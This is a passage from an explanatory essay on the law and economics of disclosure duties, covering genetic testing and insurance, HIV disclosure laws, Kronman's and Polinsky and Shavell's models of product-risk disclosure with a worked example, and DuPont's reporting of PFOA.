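| Disclosure duty | €24.00 | €31.20 | €16.40 | €23.80 |
| Consent law, if everyone else who shows no result is untested | €24.00 | €31.20 | €22.00 | €26.60 |
| Consent law, if everyone else who shows no result is hiding a red card | €18.40 | €31.20 | €16.40 | €23.80 |

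Under the disclosure duty, only five of the 67 students (7.5%) were willing to test at a cost of €2, and none were willing at €6 or €8. Under the consent law, nearly all of them tested when the cost was low. Bardey and colleagues conclude that people are extremely sensitive to discrimination risk.

The low uptake doesn't show that fear of a higher premium kept students from testing. Under the disclosure duty, testing paid €23.80 on average and not testing paid €24, so even a student who didn't mind risk would have kept the envelope closed. The test had an even chance of saving her €3.60, which is worth €1.80, and every test in the experiment cost more than that. To find out whether fear played a part, the experimenters would have needed a cheaper test. If it had cost €1, for example, opening the envelope would have paid €24.80 on average, and a student who still refused would have been giving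 up money to avoid the gamble.

Other choices in the experiment are better evidence that the students disliked risk. The students also chose between testing under a consent law and staying untested under a disclosure duty. With a €2 test, testing under the consent law paid more on average at four of the five levels of adverse selection. Yet Bardey and colleagues report that fewer than half of the students preferred that option, whatever the price of the test. Many seem to have given up a higher average payoff for a certain €24.

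The high uptake under the consent law also needs careful interpretation. In the table's middle row, opening the envelope raises a student's average by €2.60. She loses 20 cents on the test itself, which costs €2 and saves €1.80, but gains €2.80 from the insurer, which gives her the low-risk price after good news and still charges her the average price after bad news. No insurer could keep offering those terms if nearly everyone tested, because most of the customers who showed no result would then be hiding a red card. The experiment set the level of adverse selection in advance instead of letting it depend on the students' choices.

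In the bottom row, a student who leaves her envelope closed pays as much as someone at high risk, and she tests mainly to avoid that price. The results fit this explanation, since uptake under the consent law rose by nearly six points for every ten-point rise in the share of people hiding bad news. So a consent law may increase testing partly by penalising people who would rather not know, as in the earlier example of unravelling.

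### Why some economists rank a disclosure duty first

Barigozzi and Henriet (2008), in *Genetic Information*, compare all four insurance regimes in a model and rank the disclosure duty best and strict prohibition worst. Many legislatures have moved in nearly the opposite direction. In the model, people don't know their own risk at first and can take a free test. Those at high risk gain more from screening, which reduces the harm from a disease by finding it early.

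Under laissez-faire, insurers make everybody take the test, and each person pays a premium that matches her own risk. A consent law leads to the same outcome. The test is free and people can hide a bad result, so everyone takes it. Unravelling then reveals who is at high risk, because people with good results disclose them and insurers infer that the rest had bad ones.

Under strict prohibition, everyone still takes the test, but insurers may not look at the results. Insurers instead sort customers by offering two policies, one with full cover at a high price and a cheaper one that covers only part of the loss. High-risk people choose full cover, while low-risk people accept partial cover to avoid paying a high-risk price. This regime ranks last because it leaves low-risk people with less insurance than they would like.

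A disclosure duty gives people a choice they lack under the other three rules. They can take the test and end up as they would under laissez-faire, or stay untested and buy full cover at the average price. They take the test only if better screening is worth more to them than a predictable premium. Having this choice can't make them worse off, so the disclosure duty is always at least as good as the other three rules. Barigozzi and Henriet expect it to be clearly better for Huntington's disease, where a bad result greatly raises the premium and early detection doesn't help. For BRCA variants, where screening works well, people might take the test anyway, and then the disclosure duty would be no better than laissez-faire or the consent law.

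In this model, the duty is the best policy because it discourages some people from testing. Governments see those missed tests as a harm, while Barigozzi and Henriet see them as tests that weren't worth the risk of a higher premium. Their reasoning is sound for someone who bears all the consequences herself, but the model leaves out effects on relatives. A test that isn't worthwhile for the sister alone may be worthwhile once her daughters' interest in the result is counted, and she may not give that interest enough weight when she decides.

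Bardey and colleagues note that the ranking also depends on the simplifying assumptions that tests are free and that people don't differ in how they feel about knowing their risk. These assumptions ensure that everyone takes the test under a consent law. In reality, some people would find the knowledge very hard to live with, and they stay untested whatever the law. Unravelling is then incomplete, so someone who takes the test still has some protection if the result is bad.

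When people differ in this way, no regime is best for everybody. Those who would take the test under either regime do better under a consent law, because they can hide bad news. Those who would never take it do better under a disclosure duty, because they don't have to share a price with people hiding bad news. Bardey and colleagues found this pattern among their students. At the two highest test costs, at most 7.5% preferred the consent law, even with no adverse selection. A legislature choosing between the regimes is therefore partly choosing whether to favour people who want to know or people who don't.

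Strict prohibition may not belong in last place either. Its ranking depends on insurers selling partial cover to low-risk customers, but Bardey and colleagues note that there is no recorded case of an insurer imposing a deductible on customers because they showed no genetic result. If insurers instead charge everyone the same price for full cover, low-risk customers are not underinsured unless the price deters them from buying.

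In theory, people could avoid the conflict between testing and insurance by insuring against a bad result before they are tested. Barigozzi and Henriet support a proposal by the economist Alexander Tabarrok to require anyone who wants a genetic test to buy such insurance first, just as the farmers signed their agreement before the forecast. In the earlier figures, one woman in ten has a high risk, and a bad result makes her life premium £3,000 higher than a good one. A policy that pays £3,000 after a bad result would cost her £300. If the result is good, she pays that £300 and a £1,000 life premium. If it is bad, she pays £300 and a £4,000 life premium, and gets £3,000 back. Her total is £1,300 either way, and she has the result for her doctor.

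The policy would have to be compulsory, or people who had already tested in secret would be the keenest buyers. Laboratories would have to refuse anyone without proof of cover, which would be difficult to enforce now that people can order kits online. The policy would also be expensive for the people who most need the test. A woman whose mother has the variant has an even chance of a bad result, so her policy would cost £1,500. She and the insurer already know that her family history raises her risk, and it is too late for her to insure against that increase.

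### What happened under American privacy laws

The students in Toulouse were risking a few euros. *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing* (Miller and Tucker, 2015) examines what patients do, using the fact that American states adopted different genetic privacy laws at different times. The data came from 81,543 respondents to a national health survey in 2000, 2005 and 2010. Only 0.54% of them had taken a genetic test for cancer risk.

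Miller and Tucker compared three kinds of state law. Some states required a patient's informed consent before a genetic test, a medical rule unrelated to the insurance regime called a consent law. Others prohibited employers or insurers from discriminating based on genetic information. A third group gave patients control over redisclosure, either by requiring the patient's permission before anyone holding a result could pass it on or by treating the result as the patient's property. The comparison adjusted for fixed differences between states and for national changes from year to year.

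| Type of state law | Estimated change in the share of people tested |
|---|---|
| Informed consent before testing | Down 0.45 percentage points |
| Ban on discrimination | No statistically significant change |
| Patient control over redisclosure | Up 0.37 percentage points |

Those are very large effects against an average of 0.54%, equal to a fall of about 83% and a rise of about 69%. MIT News' *How privacy policies affect genetic testing*, a press release about the published version of the study, gives the percentages the other way round, with a rise of 83% and a fall of 69%. The two accounts agree on the direction of each effect but not on its size, so the exact figures are best treated with caution.

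The redisclosure finding suggests that patients are more willing to take a test if they can decide who sees the result, and an insurance consent law also gives them that control. But the finding is fragile, because Miller and Tucker found no effect when they looked at redisclosure laws alone. The effect appeared only when they accounted for the other laws too, because states that gave patients control often also required informed consent, and the two kinds of law seem to have opposite effects on testing. The adjustment is reasonable, but only a few hundred people in the survey had been tested, which is a small number for separating the effects of laws that often occur together.

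Part of the fall in testing under informed-consent laws probably has nothing to do with patients' fears. Miller and Tucker found signs that fewer hospitals offered genetic tests in states with these laws, perhaps because complying was costly. Where patients did change their minds, the consent form itself may have alerted them to risks they hadn't thought about.

The finding on discrimination bans seems to undermine the main argument for restricting insurers. If people avoid tests because they fear discrimination, a ban should lead more of them to get tested. Miller and Tucker suggest that the bans may have been too narrow or too poorly enforced to reassure people, or that patients were already keeping their results private by paying for the tests themselves. A ban might also make health insurers less willing to pay for tests, which would offset any increase in demand.

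However, the lack of a significant effect does not show that the bans had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall in testing of about a third to a rise of about two thirds. About 89% of respondents already lived under such a ban, which left few others to compare them with. In addition, many of the bans concerned health insurers and employers, so the study is only weak evidence about a law aimed at life insurers, such as Australia's.

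### Patients who say no because of insurers

Other researchers have asked patients and clinicians directly. *Cardiovascular genetic counselor decision making about discussing life insurance with patients* reports a survey of about 120 counsellors who advise people with inherited heart conditions. Of these, 77% had seen at least one patient decline a test because of worries about life insurance (83% in the United States and 63% elsewhere). This is good evidence that such refusals happen, but it doesn't show how common they are, because a counsellor who has seen a thousand patients counts towards the 77% even if only one of them refused for this reason.

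Surveys of patients address the question more directly, but they tend to be small and to miss people who avoid testing. *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia* found that seven of the 14 respondents who had declined a test, or not yet taken one, said insurance had a moderate or significant effect on their decision. One man wrote that "at the moment it is better to be in the dark". Among the 54 respondents who knew about the industry's moratorium, 78% said it had not influenced their decision about testing. Insurance may have mattered little to them, or they may not have trusted a voluntary promise that might expire.

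Research projects that offer free tests have a clearer record of who refused. The *Study protocol* for A-GLIMMER, a project that monitored the Australian moratorium, cites the American MedSeq study, in which researchers placed participants' results in their medical records. A quarter of the people who declined to take part said their main reason was fear of insurance discrimination. The protocol also cites evidence given to the Canadian Senate that more than a third of families with very sick children turned down a free study because of such fears. These figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary care, because refusing research is easier than refusing a test that a doctor recommends.

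*Breast Cancer Risk Estimation and Personal Insurance* reports that participants in a study by Keogh and colleagues were twice as likely to decline genetic testing after being told what it might mean for their insurance. The study comes close to the most useful comparison, which would be between patients who are told about the insurance consequences and similar patients who aren't. It is better evidence than an opinion survey because it concerns what people did. It also shows a problem with the idea that clinics could make a disclosure duty fair by warning patients in advance, since the warning may itself put them off testing.

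Many people take the test anyway. Most participants in *Uninsurable because of a genetic test*, another Australian study, had been tested even though many worried about discrimination, which suggests they thought the medical benefit was worth the risk. But one participant had discouraged their children from testing, despite knowing the benefits. A survey of people who attend genetic clinics would miss the children's decision not to test.

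People also refuse tests for reasons that no insurance law can change. Miller and Tucker report that in the 2010 American survey, over 30% of people whose doctors had advised a genetic test for cancer had not taken one. Cost, inconvenience and fear of the result could explain this. Miller and Tucker also mention research suggesting that people at risk of Huntington's disease may avoid the test because a positive result would make it impossible to stay optimistic. A promise that insurers will never see the result removes only a minor objection for such people.

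The evidence makes it likely that fear of insurers stops some people from being tested, and that the effect is stronger where a result has little medical use. A woman who can act on a BRCA1 result has more reason to accept the financial risk than a man who can do nothing about Huntington's disease. Barigozzi and Henriet's model predicts roughly this pattern. The pattern also somewhat weakens the public health case against a disclosure duty, because the people most easily deterred may be those who had least to gain medically. But some people with a lot to gain are deterred too, and we can't tell from the surveys how many.

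### Do people with bad results buy more insurance?

If applicants may keep their results private, insurers face adverse selection instead. The clearest evidence comes from long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and help with daily living. People with Huntington's disease often need years of such care, so a policy is very valuable to someone who knows they will develop the disease.

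Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic adverse selection*, found that people who carry the mutation are up to five times as likely as the general population to own this insurance. Because people from affected families might be more cautious, the researchers also compared tested people with and without the mutation. Carriers were again more likely to be insured, which supports the idea that people were acting on what they knew about their own risk.

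According to a summary of the study quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, about 10% of the general population had long-term care cover, compared with 50% of people at genetic risk of Huntington's disease and 50% to 75% of those who knew they had the mutation. Most of the difference therefore appears before anyone takes a test. A person whose father had the disease already knows that the risk is one in two, which is reason enough to buy a policy. A duty to disclose test results would not affect such purchases unless insurers could also ask about family history.

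People may react in a similar way to much less certain news. Zick, Mathews and colleagues followed 148 healthy people for a year in a randomised trial of genetic testing for Alzheimer's disease. The test was for a version of the APOE gene that raises the risk of the disease without making it certain. Participants who tested positive were 5.76 times as likely to have changed their long-term care insurance as those who were not told their genotype. Purchases of life, health or disability insurance did not differ significantly.

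Because the trial was randomised, it is good evidence that the news itself led people to change their cover. The exact ratio is less reliable because so few people took part. The lack of an effect on life insurance is only mildly reassuring for life insurers, because one year is a short time and people learn more from APOE about their chance of needing care than about their chance of dying young.

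These studies support a disclosure duty for some products more than for others. They show that people use genetic knowledge when they buy insurance that closely matches the risk they have learned about. The Huntington's study warned that wider testing could threaten private long-term care insurance in its present form. In that market, one known carrier may make an enormous claim, and few people without a known risk buy a policy. Life insurance has many more customers to share the cost. The way people with Huntington's disease buy long-term care insurance therefore does not justify a duty to disclose every BRCA1 result for an ordinary mortgage life insurance policy.

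### Laws that punish only people who know they have HIV

A disclosure duty can also protect people from physical harm. Many American states have made it a crime for people who know they have HIV to have sex without telling their partner. Like the insurance duty, this one applies only to what a person knows, so it gives people a similar reason not to get tested. Mark, who avoided a test so that he could tell his partners he knew of nothing wrong, could commit this crime only after testing positive.

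But the two duties don't affect the same people. A duty to disclose to insurers costs everyone with a bad result money, however honest they are. A criminal law about HIV mainly threatens people who would keep quiet after a positive test. Someone who intends to tell his partners has little to fear from it unless he is falsely accused or a partner denies having been told. If people respond to the law as economists would expect, it should discourage testing most among those who would hide the result. Their partners would then get no warning, and would also lose the protection of treatment that could make the infected person less infectious.

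There are also reasons to expect the effect to be small. The law can influence a person only if he knows about it and thinks about prosecution when deciding whether to see a doctor. A positive HIV test also leads to treatment that can keep him alive, a much larger benefit than most genetic results offer. People like Luke, who avoid testing because they are terrified of the result, would do so without any law.

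Miller and Tucker's survey included HIV tests as a check on their method, because genetic privacy laws shouldn't affect how many people take them, and the laws had no significant effect. But in states with general laws against disclosing health information, the share of people who had taken an HIV test was 2.4 percentage points higher than otherwise expected, compared with an average of 35%. This suggests that people care who will learn their result. It doesn't show whether a duty to tell a sexual partner would deter them from testing, because that is different from a hospital passing on their records.

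A legislature that worries about discouraging tests could extend the crime to people who suspect they are infected. Mark could then be guilty without a test, so he would gain much less by avoiding one. But prosecutors would have to prove what he suspected, and frightened people like Luke might face the same charge. The legislature could instead drop the criminal penalty and rely on treatment and counselling. That would remove the reason to avoid testing, but it would leave a partner with less protection against someone who knows he is infected and says nothing.

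## Should a firm have to reveal what it paid to learn about its own product?

A company that sells portable heaters could pay a laboratory to test whether they overheat. If the law requires the company to publish whatever the laboratory finds, it may decide not to test, much as a patient may put off a genetic test that an insurer could see. But a company allowed to keep a bad result secret may run the test and keep selling the heaters to people who don't know about the danger.

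The company's silence is harder to defend than that of the woman with the BRCA1 variant, because the company made the heater, profits from each sale, and has no health or family life to protect from the news. The case for letting it keep quiet therefore depends almost entirely on incentives. If firms are allowed to hide some of what they learn, they might learn more, and customers might end up better informed.

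### Kronman's argument

The idea and the argument about the oil company's survey both come from Kronman (1978), *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*. Research like that survey is worth protecting because it moves things to people who can make better use of them, such as land over an oil field to a company that will drill there. A fact learned by chance needs no such protection, because nobody had to be paid to discover it.

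Kronman concluded that people may keep to themselves what they deliberately set out to learn but must share what they learned casually. Under this rule, a homeowner who notices termites while living in her house has to tell the buyer. He argued that someone who loses the benefit of deliberate research has "an incentive to reduce (or curtail entirely) his production of such information" (quoted in Dari-Mattiacci, Onderstal and colleagues, 2025, *The Value of Silence*).

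American contract law often reaches the same results by a different rule. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of that law, sellers are expected to disclose hidden defects they know about, but buyers can usually keep quiet about hidden qualities. In one of its examples, a buyer who learns from government surveys that the land contains valuable minerals need not tell the owner. Reading a government survey costs very little, so this rule depends on whether the person with the information is the buyer or the seller, not on how much they spent to get it.

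The two rules usually give the same result because sellers tend to learn about defects by owning what they sell, while buyers tend to pay for research. The results differ for the heater company, a seller that paid to discover bad news about its product. Applied literally, Kronman's distinction lets the company keep the laboratory report secret, while the Restatement's rule would normally require it to tell buyers about a serious defect.

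### Would the firm have tested anyway?

Kronman assumes that people seek information to get a better price from the other side. Grosskopf and Medina (2006), in *Why Do We Know What We Know?*, point out that they also seek it to beat their competitors. A supplier that works out exactly what it would cost to serve a particular client can underbid rivals who quote an average price. It may win the contract, and find the research worthwhile, even if the client keeps all the savings.

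Grosskopf and Medina would therefore allow secrecy only for "exceptional" information that competition alone would not lead anyone to gather, such as the results of a search for oil. If every heater company already tests for overheating because shops refuse to stock untested heaters, a duty to disclose the results won't stop the tests, but it might stop a company from paying for a ten-year study of a rare danger that no rival is investigating. Competition also encourages testing less when a company expects a bad result, because a bad result won't win customers.

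Another objection is that some research isn't worth encouraging. Barnett (1992), in *Rational Bargaining Theory and Contract*, discusses *Laidlaw v Organ*, an 1817 Supreme Court case. A tobacco buyer in New Orleans had early news that the War of 1812 was over, which would end a naval blockade and raise the price. The seller asked whether he knew anything that might affect the price, and the buyer kept quiet. The Court held that he had no duty to share the news. But everyone would have heard it within hours, so learning it early mainly moved money from the seller to the buyer. The philosopher Jules Coleman therefore thinks the case for secrecy depends on whether the information helps people use resources better or mostly redistributes wealth.

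Barnett still defends the buyer, arguing that his purchases would push up the price and so spread the news. But he limits this defence to facts about the market. If a customer says he assumes some eggs are Grade A, a seller who knows they are worse commits fraud by staying silent. A tendency to overheat is a fact about the heater itself, so Barnett's defence would not cover the company either. The test meets Coleman's standard, because customers can use the result to decide whether to buy. That is a good reason to want the test done, but it doesn't show that secrecy is the best way to encourage testing.

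### Why buyers may need secrecy more than sellers

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes from a model that requiring sellers to disclose what they know is desirable, but that buyers may need to be allowed to keep silent if they are to gather useful information. When disclosure is voluntary, both buyers and sellers are too keen to investigate.

Suppose a survey costs £1,000 and would help the next owner use a house better, adding £3,000 to its value on average. A seller who has to publish the survey can charge £3,000 more on average, so she pays for it. She wouldn't if it added only £500. Her gain matches the value she creates, which is what the law should aim for. If she could hide a bad survey, she could also profit by selling a damaged house at the price of a sound one, so she might commission surveys that weren't worth their cost. If a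 buyer paid for the same survey and had to show it to the owner, the owner would raise the price, leaving the buyer nothing to cover the £1,000.

Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, note that Shavell's result for sellers depends on two assumptions: that the seller has all the bargaining power, and so captures the whole gain from the survey, and that she and the buyer start out equally ignorant. But someone who has lived in a house for ten years may already suspect that there is water under the foundations. If she must publish any survey she commissions, she may avoid commissioning one so that buyers treat her as an ordinary, uninformed seller. Owners of sound houses may then pay for needless surveys to avoid being confused with her.

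In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, mandatory disclosure does better than voluntary disclosure. Voluntary disclosure can do better if house surveys cost some owners more than others, or if the seller can repair or improve the house before selling it. These exceptions seem relevant to manufacturers, whose engineers often have some idea which products are likely to fail a test. Bar-Gill and Porat also consider requiring sellers to disclose what they know, but only after the sale. A heater company would then have more reason to test than if it had to disclose before the sale, and customers could still learn to use the heater safely, though they might have paid too much for it.

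A right to silence also does little for a company if buyers can ask questions. If a customer asks whether the company tested the product and got a bad result, and the company has to answer truthfully, voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory. Bar-Gill and Porat conclude that a real right to silence would need a right to lie in reply. German courts accept a similar right for a job applicant whom an employer asks whether she is pregnant, but she is protecting herself from discrimination, whereas the company would be lying about a danger to the person asking. Few people would want to give companies that right. Without it, a right to silence mainly protects a manufacturer from ordinary shoppers, who rarely get to question it, and not from a hospital or retailer that asks before placing a large order.

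### Information that arrives unsought

Kronman's other claim, that people should have to share what they learn by chance, has more support. Pavan and Tirole (2022) studied it in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, using a model in which two parties are about to sign a standard contract that may not suit their needs.

In one model, a builder and a client plan to use a standard design. Before signing, the builder can pay to check whether it will work on the site. If he finds a problem, he can tell the client and they can agree on a better design. He can also sign first and raise the problem later, after the client has agreed to a price based on the standard design and some work has been wasted. In this model, mandatory disclosure means punishing the builder severely for raising the problem late.

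Pavan and Tirole say that mandatory disclosure is always optimal if the information arrives without anyone looking for it, but only under strong conditions if someone has to look. When the firm already knows about the problem, the rule prevents a harmful delay and can't discourage the firm from looking. When the firm would have to pay to find out, it may not bother if it can't profit from what it finds. In the extreme case, according to Pavan and Tirole, the law "de facto mandates disclosure of non-existing information".

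In their detailed results, timing also matters, because a court often can't tell whether the builder knew of the problem when he signed or found it a month later. If it punishes him in both cases, a builder who really did learn of the problem late has a reason to hide it while the work continues. Mandatory disclosure therefore works best when people often learn things by chance before signing and rarely afterwards. A manufacturer, however, learns much of what it knows about a product's safety by chance after the sale, from complaints and returns. A duty to share such information makes sense only if the firm can report it promptly without being treated as though it had known all along.

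### How firms behave when they can hide bad results

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) applied the question to firms that sell to consumers. Each firm in their model makes a different product and doesn't know how much harm that product will do. The firm can pay for a test that reveals the expected harm exactly, and can prove the result to buyers. Testing costs some firms more than others. Buyers know how dangerous products are in general, but can't tell whether a particular firm has tested. In the basic version of the model, firms don't have to compensate anyone for harm.

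Let π(h) be the profit a firm makes when buyers expect harm h. The more harm they expect, the lower its profit. Under mandatory disclosure, buyers know that a silent firm hasn't tested, so they expect average harm, E(h). A test is then worth

E[π(h)] − π(E(h))

to the firm, which is its average profit after testing minus its profit without testing. This is positive because a firm that knows the result can set a price to match it. But the firm usually can't capture the whole benefit of the information, because it sells to many people at one price and some of them would have paid more. It may therefore skip a test that would have been worth doing. In Shavell's earlier model, the seller had no such problem because she had all the bargaining power.

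Under voluntary disclosure, a firm publishes good results and hides bad ones. Buyers expect this, so they assume that a silent firm's product is somewhat worse than average. Call the harm they expect from it H. A result is good enough to publish if it is below H, and a test is worth

the chance of a good result × (average profit after a good result − π(H)).

A test is always worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. A firm with a bad result can hide it and earn more than it would by publishing. Buyers also suspect firms that haven't tested of hiding bad results, so those firms earn less than they would under mandatory disclosure.

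Unravelling would force firms to reveal all their bad results only if every firm knew how safe its own product was. Here, some firms are silent because they have never tested. Their products are average, which makes the silent group look better, and firms with bad results can hide among them, as an insurance applicant with a bad genetic test can hide among the untested.

Firms that never tested their product would like to prove it, but Polinsky and Shavell assume they can't, because an outside auditor could not be sure there was no hidden report. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues find the same pattern among buyers, with the good and bad news reversed. Expert buyers who discover that an item is worthless say so to get a lower price, while those who discover that it is very valuable stay silent, so sellers can't tell them from buyers who know nothing.

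Mandatory disclosure therefore has two advantages. Buyers learn the bad news that firms have, and they don't wrongly suspect firms that haven't tested of hiding bad results. Voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, and some of them find and publish good news that nobody would otherwise have had. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better overall.

### A worked example

Suppose that the price a firm can charge is

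p = 10 − q − H

where q is the number of units it sells and H is the harm that buyers expect from each unit. Production costs nothing. A product does harm of either 2 or 6, with equal chances, so the average is 4. Some firms can test for 1.2, and the rest would find a test far too expensive.

When buyers expect harm H, a firm maximises its profit by selling (10 − H)/2 units, and earns (10 − H)²/4. It earns 9 if buyers expect the average harm of 4, 16 if they know the harm is 2, and 4 if they know it is 6. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 10 on average before paying for the test, which is 1 more than it earns without testing. The test costs 1.2, so no firm tests.

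Total welfare is what the product is worth to buyers, minus the harm and the cost of any test. If the true harm is h, this comes to

(10 − h)q − q²/2

before subtracting the cost of testing. An untested product sells 3 units and produces welfare of 13.5. If firms tested and published the results, the safe product would produce 24 and the dangerous one 6, for an average of 15. The test is therefore worth 1.5 to society, and it costs 1.2, but no firm will pay for it because it brings the firm only 1.

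Now let firms hide bad results, and suppose half of them can test cheaply. For every 100 firms, 25 find that their product is safe and say so. The silent group contains 50 untested firms and 25 that are hiding a bad result, so buyers expect harm of

(50 × 4 + 25 × 6) / 75 = 4.67.

A silent firm earns 7.11. A firm that tests has an even chance of earning 16 or 7.11, which averages 11.56. The test is therefore worth 4.44, and every firm that can test cheaply does so. More than half of the increase in the test's value from 1 to 4.44 comes from the fall in untested firms' profit from 9 to 7.11. Firms test partly because others treat ignorance with suspicion, as with the Toulouse students under a consent law.

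The table shows average welfare per firm under three rules. Under the rule in the last row, firms that can test cheaply must do so and publish the result.

| Rule | Half of firms can test cheaply | Nine in ten can test cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure, testing optional | 13.50 | 13.50 |
| Voluntary disclosure, testing optional | 13.40 | 13.65 |
| Duty to test and to disclose | 13.65 | 13.77 |

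When half of the firms can test cheaply, voluntary disclosure does slightly worse than mandatory disclosure. The extra tests are useful, but suspicious buyers avoid some untested products they should have bought, and welfare from each of those falls from 13.5 to 12.44. When nine in ten firms can test cheaply, few products go untested, so this suspicion does less harm and voluntary disclosure does better. With these figures, it is better only if more than three quarters of firms can test cheaply.

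The ranking also depends on the price of the test. If it cost 0.8 instead of 1.2, firms would test under either rule, so allowing secrecy would have no benefit. With half the firms able to test, welfare would be 13.85 under mandatory disclosure and 13.60 under voluntary disclosure. If the test cost 3, firms that could hide bad results would still buy it, although it is worth only 1.5 to society.

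In Polinsky and Shavell's examples, whether mandatory or voluntary disclosure is better depends on how likely a product is to be dangerous. Nine in ten buyers value the product at 5 and the rest at 7, harm is either 4 or 6, and half of the firms can test their product at a cost of 0.2. If four products in five have the lower harm, those firms test under both rules, and mandatory disclosure is better (0.79 versus 0.70). If one product in four has the lower harm, no firm tests under mandatory disclosure, and voluntary disclosure is better (0.163 versus 0.15).

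These totals treat a pound of profit and a pound of harm to a customer as equally important. In the worked example, when half of the firms can test, a firm that hides a bad result earns 7.11 instead of 4. Its customers together gain nothing, instead of the 2 they would have gained if they had known the truth. Total welfare from that product still rises, because the firm's high price would otherwise have kept sales too low. This won't reassure someone who thinks customers have a right to know about a danger before they accept it, and the model cannot represent such a right.

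### What changes when firms pay for the harm

Under a negligence rule, a firm has to pay for harm only if it took too little care in making the product. Polinsky and Shavell assume that courts set the standard of care correctly and firms meet it to avoid paying. Buyers therefore bear any harm that still occurs, and either disclosure rule can still be better.

Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm however careful it was. If compensation is complete, buyers don't need to know how dangerous a product is, so it makes no difference whether the firm has to tell them. What the firm knows still affects what they buy, even if they are never told, because the firm adds the expected compensation to its price. In the worked example, a firm charges 8 if it knows its product is dangerous and 6 if it knows the product is safe.

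But strict liability doesn't solve the problem of too little testing. The firm now pays for the harm, but its profits in each case are the same as before, so a test is still worth 1 and costs 1.2. Firms therefore don't test, and welfare is 13.5 under both disclosure rules.

Customers may also be able to protect themselves, for example by keeping a heater away from the curtains. Polinsky and Shavell point out that full compensation would make them less careful, so courts would have to reduce or refuse compensation to careless users. The firm would then want to publish even bad results, because customers who know about the danger will take precautions and file fewer claims. In practice, compensation is often incomplete. Money can't bring back someone who died in a fire, and a small company may go bankrupt before it pays. In such cases, customers still need the information even if the firm is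 strictly liable.

### Requiring the test as well as the result

Firms in this model can avoid mandatory disclosure by not testing, which is the main argument for allowing secrecy. Polinsky and Shavell observe that this argument would disappear if a government could perfectly regulate testing, so the government should then also require firms to disclose what they find. In the worked example, combining the two policies gives the highest welfare in both columns.

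A duty to test also makes a duty to disclose easier to enforce. If testing is optional, an official who suspects a company is hiding a bad report has to prove that the report exists. If testing is required, the company must produce a report or admit that it broke the law. Polinsky and Shavell assume that governments can discover hidden results because they can demand documents and make people testify under oath, but those powers are slow and expensive to use.

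Governments can't regulate testing perfectly, however, because they often don't know which tests are worthwhile. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American rules that make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier. Suppose, in the worked example, that nine in ten firms can test for 1.2 but the rest would have to pay 8. Requiring them all to test would lower average welfare to 13.12, which is worse than having no tests.

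A subsidy could avoid some of these mistakes. A test in the example is worth 1 to the firm and 1.5 to society, so a government could pay 0.5 to any firm that tests and publishes the result. Firms would then test whenever testing cost less than 1.5, and the government wouldn't need to know which firms had costs that low. The government would still need to know roughly how much the information was worth, and taxpayers would have to pay companies to investigate their own products.

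### Repairs, inattentive buyers and outsiders

The case for letting firms hide bad results is weaker if they can use those results to fix the product. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm can't make its product safer after testing it. Suppose a test also shows the firm how to make a dangerous product safe for a one-off cost of 5. After a bad result, the firm can earn 16 − 5 = 11 by repairing the product, instead of 4 by selling it as it is. Under mandatory disclosure, the test is now worth 4.5 instead of 1, and every firm that can test for 1.2 does so. Many real tests show firms how to fix their products, and firms have good reason to run them even if they must publish the results.

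The model also assumes that buyers notice when a firm is silent and draw the right conclusion. Many shoppers never wonder whether a company has tested a heater. If all buyers assumed that a silent firm's product was average, a firm with a bad result would sell 3 units at a price of 3, and its customers would together be 1.5 worse off than if they had bought nothing. Secrecy is therefore more dangerous in a market of inattentive shoppers than among professional buyers who ask for test reports.

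Most importantly, all the harm in the model falls on buyers. A heater fire can spread to the flat next door, and the neighbours had no say in the purchase. Customers may pay more for a heater that is safe for them, but they have less reason to pay for their neighbours' safety. If all the harm fell on neighbours and customers ignored it, the company in the worked example would sell 5 units at a price of 5 whatever a test showed. The test would then be worth nothing to the company under either disclosure rule, so letting the company hide bad results would not encourage it to test.

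Telling customers about the danger may not protect the neighbours either, since customers may buy the heater anyway. Strict liability towards the neighbours would help, because the company would have to pay for their losses and so would again gain from knowing how large they were. But if the losses are too large for the company to pay, or nobody can trace the fire to the heater, the company still has too little reason to test. For dangers of this kind, the law may have to require the test and a report of the result to someone with the power to stop sales.

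## How do safety laws treat firms that know, and firms that avoid knowing?

If a law requires a heater company to report only the fire risks it knows about, a company that never looks for them has nothing to report. Lawmakers have dealt with this in four main ways, which they often combine. The table shows what each would mean for the heater company.

| Legal design | If the company never tests | If it tests and finds a fire risk |
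|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-triggered duty | It has nothing to report | It must report the risk |
| Imputed knowledge | The law treats it as knowing what a reasonable inquiry would have shown | It must report the risk |
| Required testing | It may not sell the heater | The regulator sees the result and can block sales |
| Leniency for self-reporting | It faces the full penalty if someone else finds a violation | It pays little or nothing if it promptly reports and fixes the problem |

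### What DuPont knew about PFOA

Under section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical company's duty to report a risk depends on what it knows. The company must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, unless it knows the agency has already been told. EPA guidance allows 30 calendar days. Whether a risk is substantial depends on how serious and how likely the harm is. The chemical's economic benefits don't count, so a company can't withhold the information because it thinks the product is worth the danger.

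The section doesn't require anyone to run a study. It also makes no exception for costly research, so Kronman's distinction between deliberate and casual discovery doesn't affect the duty to report. A company must report what it learns from research it paid for, just as it must report what it learns from a customer's letter.

The best-known case concerns PFOA, a chemical DuPont had used since 1951 to make Teflon products at a plant in West Virginia. According to a memorandum on the settlement posted by the EPA (2013), DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies in 1981 and obtained the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta. In 1987 it learned that PFOA levels in tap water from homes near the plant exceeded its own guideline of one part per billion, and samples from 1988 and 1991 confirmed this. The EPA found out in March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer in a class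 action against DuPont, sent it the company's documents.

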